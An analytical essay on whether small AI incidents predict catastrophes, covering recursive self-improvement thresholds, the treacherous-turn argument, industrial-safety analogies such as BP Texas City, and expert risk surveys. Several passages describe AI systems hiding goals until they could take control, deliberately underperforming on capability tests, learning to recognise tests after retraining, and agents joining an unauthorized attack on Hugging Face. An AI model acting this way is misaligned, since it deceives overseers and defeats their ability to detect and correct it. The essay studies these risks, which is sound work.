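AI companies already use their models to write code for the next ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate without more researchers or computing power. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.

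The threshold is an elasticity of 1. The elasticity here is the percentage by which the size of the next improvement increases when efficiency rises by 1%. If it is exactly 1, algorithms that are 10% better lead to improvements that are 10% larger, so efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, the growth rate has fallen by 37% if the elasticity is 0.8 and risen by 58% if it is 1.2.

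This elasticity is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors this effect alone is well below 1. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates self-sustaining growth with the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction kept growing once each neutron led to slightly more than one new neutron. He does not offer this as an argument by analogy. The reactor went from a steady level to exponential growth, but AI progress is already roughly exponential. If AI research passed its threshold by a small margin, the growth rate would start to creep upwards, which would be hard to notice in a few months of data.

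Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, so they judge present feedback too weak to sustain acceleration.

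They also think it is getting stronger, and an average can hide a recent rise. If each of the first ten points had made research only 4% more productive, each of the last six would have had to add about 18%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but they also cite estimates of 2.5-fold and tenfold for efficiency. If effort still triples, the required gain is 18% per point with the lower estimate and 7% with the higher one, and current feedback would already be past the 7% threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster, and if the same progress takes more effort, the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to internal use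 of coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

Acceleration might also stop soon after it began. Suppose AI can improve only some steps of a training process, and those steps use half of its computing power. Even if they eventually needed none, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Shortages of data, human judgement or computing power for experiments could impose similar limits. The gains might be confined to tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics.

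Faster research would leave less time to build safeguards and make records of past incidents outdated sooner, though it is not itself a harm. Those records would not reveal the threshold, because they do not measure how much AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures that would help, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.

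### Systems that wait until they could win

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with goals its developers would reject cooperates while it is too weak to seize control, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it tried and failed. It stops cooperating once it is strong enough to succeed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can test their methods only on systems that could not take over, but the methods have to work the first time on one that could.

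Suppose a system values control at 100, continued cooperation at 20 and a failed attempt to take control at 0. It gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 20%, so that is the threshold. At 5%, 10% and 15% it makes no attempt, so the record contains no trend to extrapolate. The control parameter is the system's capability relative to the safeguards around it.

Small events are uninformative in the lake because of how the water and plants interact, but here they are missing because the AI system avoids them. The system might also interfere with other measurements, for example by deliberately doing badly on capability tests. Yudkowsky remarks that uranium bricks, by contrast, do not try to push a control rod back out of a reactor.

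How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how often a waiting system would slip up. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is waiting for an opportunity. If such a system never slipped up, any number of clean runs would leave the estimate at 10%. If it slipped up once in 1,000 runs on average, 5,000 clean runs would lower the estimate to below 0.1%.

The system would probably make mistakes, because it would have to keep the same goals across many separate conversations and judge its chances accurately without safe practice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait until nobody could stop them, so at least some current systems misbehave early and visibly. But those agents were pursuing rewards in a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do if it wanted control.

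Developers could also stage situations in which a takeover appears possible. This could catch a system that is waiting for such a chance, but only if it cannot tell that the situation is staged.

### The case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. According to *thomas larsen's shortform*, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice. Larsen thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that people define in several ways.

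AI research could have a threshold even if growth is gradual, since growth accelerates only slowly when the elasticity is just above 1. Gradual growth is a stronger objection to a treacherous turn. If AI systems improve in small steps, many systems of middling ability will exist before one could seize control, and some will probably try too early or clumsily.

But gradual change does not guarantee useful warnings. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes two failures from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In one, people lose the ability to measure whether AI systems are doing what people want, and the systems eventually stop cooperating with efforts to improve oversight. In the other, patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence become more common, largely unnoticed, until they dominate. In both cases the harm grows while records of it become less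 reliable, so reported incidents could fall because oversight is failing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades because organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. In their view, a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it much power. One objection is that a deceptive system waiting for an opportunity would also do that work reliably.

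Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This suggests slow adoption, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy. It is much weaker evidence against self-sustaining AI research, which requires heavy use of AI only inside the companies that develop it.

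In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project calls this the biggest disagreement between the two sides. The group, which forecasts AI development, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which it thinks estimates based on today's limits will no longer apply. Much of the dispute about a sudden seizure of control is therefore about the returns to AI research, which companies could measure much better than they do now. The rest is about AI systems' goals, and those measurements would not settle it.

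### A model with no small losses

In Perrier's toy model, the control parameter fluctuates at random and sometimes crosses a threshold, below which the loss is zero. Perrier claims that the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of a crossing. If this were right, regulators could control catastrophic risk by keeping the parameter away from the threshold, without estimating how large a catastrophe would be.

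His theorem states that the chance of a loss greater than y equals the chance that the parameter exceeds the threshold by at least η(y), a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. He derives this by assuming that the state the system jumps to becomes infinitely distant as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. As y grows, the chance of a loss greater than y levels off at the chance of a crossing, whereas it would fall towards zero if all losses were finite. Taken literally, the theorem therefore requires every crossing to cause an infinite loss.

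Perrier's own fold example shows the opposite. The distance to the new state is proportional to the square root of how far the parameter has passed the threshold, so the loss starts at zero and becomes large only if the parameter goes far beyond the threshold.

Suppose the parameter has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and its overshoot has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If the loss is the square root of the overshoot, the chance of a loss above 1 is about 0.4% and the chance of a loss above 3 is about one in 800,000, so the tail is thin. Extreme losses would be common only if the parameter often took extreme values, and the threshold doesn't explain why it would.

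His example formula, x³ − αx, also has no steady state when the parameter α is below its threshold of zero, although the model is supposed to have a safe one there. In this formula, a stable state appears as α rises past zero, whereas the danger he has in mind is that a safe state disappears.

Most of the proposed AI thresholds poorly fit the assumption that losses are zero below the threshold. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents is too small to sustain itself but still succeeds in one of every ten attempts to gain unauthorized resources. The assumption best fits the treacherous turn, in which the system chooses to do no harm until it can win.

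## Are small AI incidents evidence about large ones?

Two common arguments about AI risk assume that small and large harms come from the same process, yet they reach opposite conclusions.

An optimist argues that smaller disasters should come before a catastrophe. If deaths from AI followed a power law with a = 1, we would expect about 1,000 disasters with at least 1,000 deaths for each one with at least a million. The optimist sees no such series of disasters and concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. A pessimist argues that recorded AI incidents are multiplying, so a catastrophe must be getting close.

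Both arguments depend on a stable ratio between small and large harms. The optimist infers that the largest harms are rare because mid-sized ones are missing, while the pessimist infers that the largest harms are becoming more likely because small ones are more common. Neither conclusion follows if a catastrophe would come from a different mechanism. Even if the ratio is stable, a fourfold rise in incidents would make catastrophes four times as frequent, but they may still be very rare.

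### A test with Bayes' rule

We can use Bayes' rule to measure how much a record should change our minds. We multiply each hypothesis's initial probability by the chance of seeing the record if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a record contains 1,500 AI incidents, none more than 10,000 times the minimum size, and we initially consider three hypotheses equally likely. Under two of them, incident sizes follow different power laws. Under the third, very large harms happen only above a threshold that AI has not yet crossed.

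| Hypothesis | Expected incidents above 10,000 times the minimum | Chance of seeing none | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 15 | 3 in 10 million | 33% | under 1 in a million |
| Power law, a = 1 | 0.15 | 86% | 33% | 46% |
| Uncrossed threshold | 0 | 100% | 33% | 54% |

The optimist is right about the heaviest tail. If a were 0.5, the record would almost certainly contain some very large incidents, and it contains none. Their absence rules out exponents below about 0.67 with 95% confidence. But it is very weak evidence against a = 1, because at that exponent the absence would be surprising only in a record of about 30,000 incidents or more.

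The test makes the threshold hypothesis more probable only because it eliminates a competing hypothesis. The record is no evidence about whether AI will cross the threshold later. The threshold hypothesis and the hypothesis that AI is incapable of very large harm both predict the same empty record, so the record should not change the odds we give one against the other.

By the same test, each additional small incident without a large one is slight evidence for a thinner tail, so a fast-growing list of only minor harms makes the pessimist's heavy-tailed hypothesis less likely.

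People who expect change to be gradual expect failed or clumsy attempts before AI systems could seize control, so they can take some comfort if none have been recorded. If we thought there was a 50% chance of seeing such an attempt by now if the threshold were close, seeing none would halve the odds that it is close. How much comfort to take therefore depends on how confidently we expect warnings, and we can't determine that from the record itself.

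A real record would be harder to use than the imagined one, because the databases only grade incidents and the AI systems involved keep changing.

### Heinrich's triangle

Safety engineers have argued about the same assumption for decades. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who studied workplace accidents for an American insurance company, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes how later authors adapted his triangle diagram of these figures, for example by adding a layer of 600 unsafe acts at the bottom.

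Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, distinguish the claim that minor and major accidents occur in a triangular ratio from the claim that they have similar causes. People often treat these as one claim, but the ratio can hold even when the causes differ. Suppose a warehouse has 290 back strains a year from lifting boxes and ten serious injuries from forklifts. The ratio is exactly Heinrich's, but lighter boxes would prevent strains without making the forklifts safer.

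Krause (2010) writes in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* that managers who rely on the triangle have to assume, among other things, that preventing 20% of minor injuries will also prevent 20% of major ones. But The Safety Mag reports that minor injuries declined steadily over ten years while the number of serious injuries and deaths did not change. Some of the decline might reflect less reporting of minor injuries, but that would be another reason not to use them as a measure of danger.

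In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors, recalls that the conditions that killed workers there had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He found Heinrich's triangle a "huge barrier" when he tried to persuade senior managers of this. Manuele (2017), another veteran of the field, wants safety professionals to stop using Heinrich's premises.

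Data from American mines offer more support for Heinrich. Yorio and Moore studied records from more than 25,000 establishments, and they said in an interview, ISHN's *The safety triangle*, that the triangle appeared under some definitions of severity but not others. When they measured severity by days of work lost, the effect weakened steadily as injuries became less severe. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats.

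These results justify attention to a mine with many injuries, especially serious ones. They do not show that preventing sprains prevents deaths, because a badly run or unusually dangerous mine could have more accidents of every kind. The researchers left the question of common causes to future work. Similarly, an AI company with many minor incidents might be more careless than its competitors and so more likely to cause a major one, even if the minor and major incidents had quite different immediate causes.

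### The refinery with few injuries

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without drawing any off, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the resulting cloud of vapour exploded. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

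BP's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) concludes that this rate misled BP about the risk of a major accident. A BP vice-president responsible for refining safety told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates were improving.

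The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which former Secretary of State James Baker chaired, reached the same conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety from process safety. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one worker at a time, while failures in a chemical process can release enough material or energy to hurt many. Shoes with better grip reduce the injury rate but don't stop pipes from corroding. BP had therefore been using the rate of one kind of accident to judge the risk of another kind with different causes.

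By contrast, a more relevant kind of small event became more common. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times material escaped from the refinery's pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the refinery.

The CSB looked for warning signs after the explosion, so its findings cannot show how often such a rise in leaks leads to a disaster. Another refinery might have as many leaks for years without an explosion. But a leak, unlike a sprained ankle, is at least a possible first step towards an explosion.

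### Counting steps instead of harms

Accident precursor analysis builds on this difference. Analysts work out the chain of steps a large accident would require, then count a small event as evidence if it shows that one of the steps can happen, regardless of how much harm it did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this approach to estimate how close a reactor incident came to damaging the core, given what had already failed.

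The Texas City accident began when a tower was overfilled and liquid escaped through the stack, but it also required a spark and people nearby. The CSB found that the same vent system had released material in eight earlier incidents, and that BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had also risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. A count of injuries would omit any of these events that hurt nobody.

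Suppose an accident happens only if three safeguards fail together, and engineers think each fails independently once in 100 uses. They would expect one accident in a million uses. If the first safeguard then fails five times in 50 uses, its failure rate is closer to one in ten, and the estimate rises to one accident in 100,000 uses, even though no accident has happened.

Accidents are much more likely when safeguards fail from a common cause. BP restarted the tower despite reported faults in its level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure control valve, and a separate high-level alarm also failed. If the other two safeguards in the example each fail half the time when the first one does, the estimate rises to one accident in 40 uses.

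The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is important as a precursor because it showed that hundreds of AI agents can take part in an unauthorized attack on an outside company. It did not show that agents can survive a determined attempt to shut them down, or that they would seek lasting control rather than a better test score. Hundreds of recorded frauds provide almost no evidence about any of these things.

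A precursor is more informative when the step it demonstrates had seemed unlikely. If analysts already considered the step 90% likely, learning that it is certain raises their estimated probability of the whole chain by only about a ninth. If they considered it 1% likely, the estimate could rise a hundredfold.

Precursor analysis can still miss a catastrophe if nobody has imagined the chain of events that leads to it. An engineer who listed only the steps behind Europe's earlier blackouts would have left out the excess voltage that caused the 2025 blackout. Analysts also need to write the chains down in advance. Otherwise almost any incident will look like a warning, because observers can always find some step of some chain in a minor failure.

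### What small incidents reveal about different harms

The term "AI incidents" covers harms that probably have quite different structures. The table's last column rates how well the evidence supports the suggested structure, not how likely the harm is.

| Harm | Plausible structure | What small incidents would reveal | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and errors | Many separate events, probably with a heavy tail | How often somewhat larger losses of the same kind occur | Moderate |
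| Software outages | Cascades, plus single faults that hit many users at once | How failures spread, but little about a fault in a widely shared model | Moderate to low |
| Spreading agents | Branching process with a threshold, and perhaps a critical group size | The reproduction number in small groups, but not whether it rises in large ones | Low |
| AI-aided weapons | Threshold in what attackers can do, followed by attacks of very different sizes | Which steps AI makes easier, but hardly anything about the number of deaths | Low |
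| Loss of control | Threshold, possibly one that a system would hide | Whether particular steps can happen; a lack of incidents would mean little | Low |

Fraud is the best case for extrapolation because many criminals act separately and leave many victims, so there could eventually be enough records to estimate a slope. Extrapolating far would still be unwise. An automated system running thousands of conversations does not have the natural limit of a criminal who talks to one victim at a time, so very large frauds might belong to a second regime.

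Outages are less predictable because so many customers rely on the same few models. A thousand small failures with separate causes would not show how likely one of those models is to fail for everyone at once.

With weapons, it makes more sense to measure what AI adds to an attacker's abilities than to count attacks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind that the research organization RAND published in 2024. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This is useful evidence about the models in the exercise, but if the danger has a threshold, it is weak evidence about later ones, because a model just below the threshold and one far below it could both produce a negative result. Repeating the exercise with each new model would be more informative, particularly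 if the organizers scored how far each team got instead of recording only success or failure.

One well-documented case of agents recruiting other agents outside a test would be better evidence about agents that spread than any number of chatbot mistakes.

### When developers fix what they see

Developers repair AI systems after failures, so a fall in minor incidents may not mean that a catastrophe has become less likely. Suppose a system has ten common faults, each causing 100 minor incidents a year, and one rare fault with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the developer fixes nine of the common faults, minor incidents fall from 1,000 a year to 100, but the rare fault remains as dangerous as before. An analyst who assumed a constant ratio between minor incidents and catastrophes would wrongly conclude that the chance of a catastrophe had fallen to 0.1%.

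The result would be different if all the faults had a common cause, such as agents having access to more accounts than they need. Restricting that access could prevent both the minor incidents and the catastrophe. To judge what a falling incident count means, we need to know what the developer changed.

Some repairs could make the incident record less reliable as evidence. If a model breaks a rule during tests and the developer retrains it until it stops, the retraining may have removed the tendency or taught the model to recognize the tests. Suppose retraining removes the tendency 80% of the time and hides it the other 20%. Every retrained model then passes, but one in five still has the problem. A new test that was not used in the retraining would provide better evidence, as long as the model cannot recognize that one either.

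Success can also make the remaining failures more damaging. A company whose agents make few visible mistakes has a reason to give them more access and less supervision, much as the operators of a reliable grid can run it closer to its limits. Suppressing small fires is a less exact comparison, because unburnt vegetation builds up by itself, whereas a company has to decide to give its agents more access.

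Pressure to have a good record can also make the record less accurate. Texas City's 2005 business plan warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". The CSB recommends that companies also track whether safety work gets done, such as whether inspections happen on time. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions recommended in its investigations of process safety incidents. AI companies could publish similar figures, such as how many known failures they have fixed, how long the fixes took and whether the failures came back.

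### Estimates that rest on judgement

Because incident counts provide so little evidence about the tail, researchers have asked experts instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may then revise their estimates.

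The experts considered 24 risks, from false information to AI-aided weapons. For 18 of them, the panel's average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no additional measures. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The highest figure that Saeri and colleagues highlight is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed pragmatic safety measures were in place.

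Extrapolating from an incident record would give much lower figures. If the smallest incident in the imagined record cost $10,000, a loss of $100 billion would be ten million times larger. With a = 1, another 1,500 incidents would have about a one in 7,000 chance of including such a loss, and 150,000 incidents would have about a 1.5% chance. The experts may be right, but the record cannot confirm their figures, which must reflect a heavier tail, harms that incident counts leave out, or mechanisms that have not yet produced any incidents.

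Saeri and colleagues write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The 95% confidence interval around the highest estimate runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion. A larger panel would narrow the interval without necessarily bringing it closer to the true risk. Averages can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel say 2% and the rest say 50%, the average is nearly 12%.

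The estimates are also hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe has two very unequal thresholds. If we value a life at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Experts who were thinking mainly of money were therefore estimating the chance of a much smaller disaster than those who were thinking of deaths. Readers also can't combine the estimates as if the risks were independent. Doing so for 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, would give an 85% chance of at least one, but many of the risks overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for instance, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability.

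The survey is better evidence of which risks experts consider most serious than of how large any of them is. It also gives good reason not to treat the absence of past disasters as decisive, because people who study AI closely expect harms unlike those on record.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, although no such attack had ever happened.

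In their mathematical model, this process gives better estimates than past events alone, but that result depends on whether the specialists can assign sensible probabilities to events that have never happened. Their estimates would still be judgements, but a detailed scenario breaks a catastrophe into steps, some of which researchers can test or look for among small incidents.
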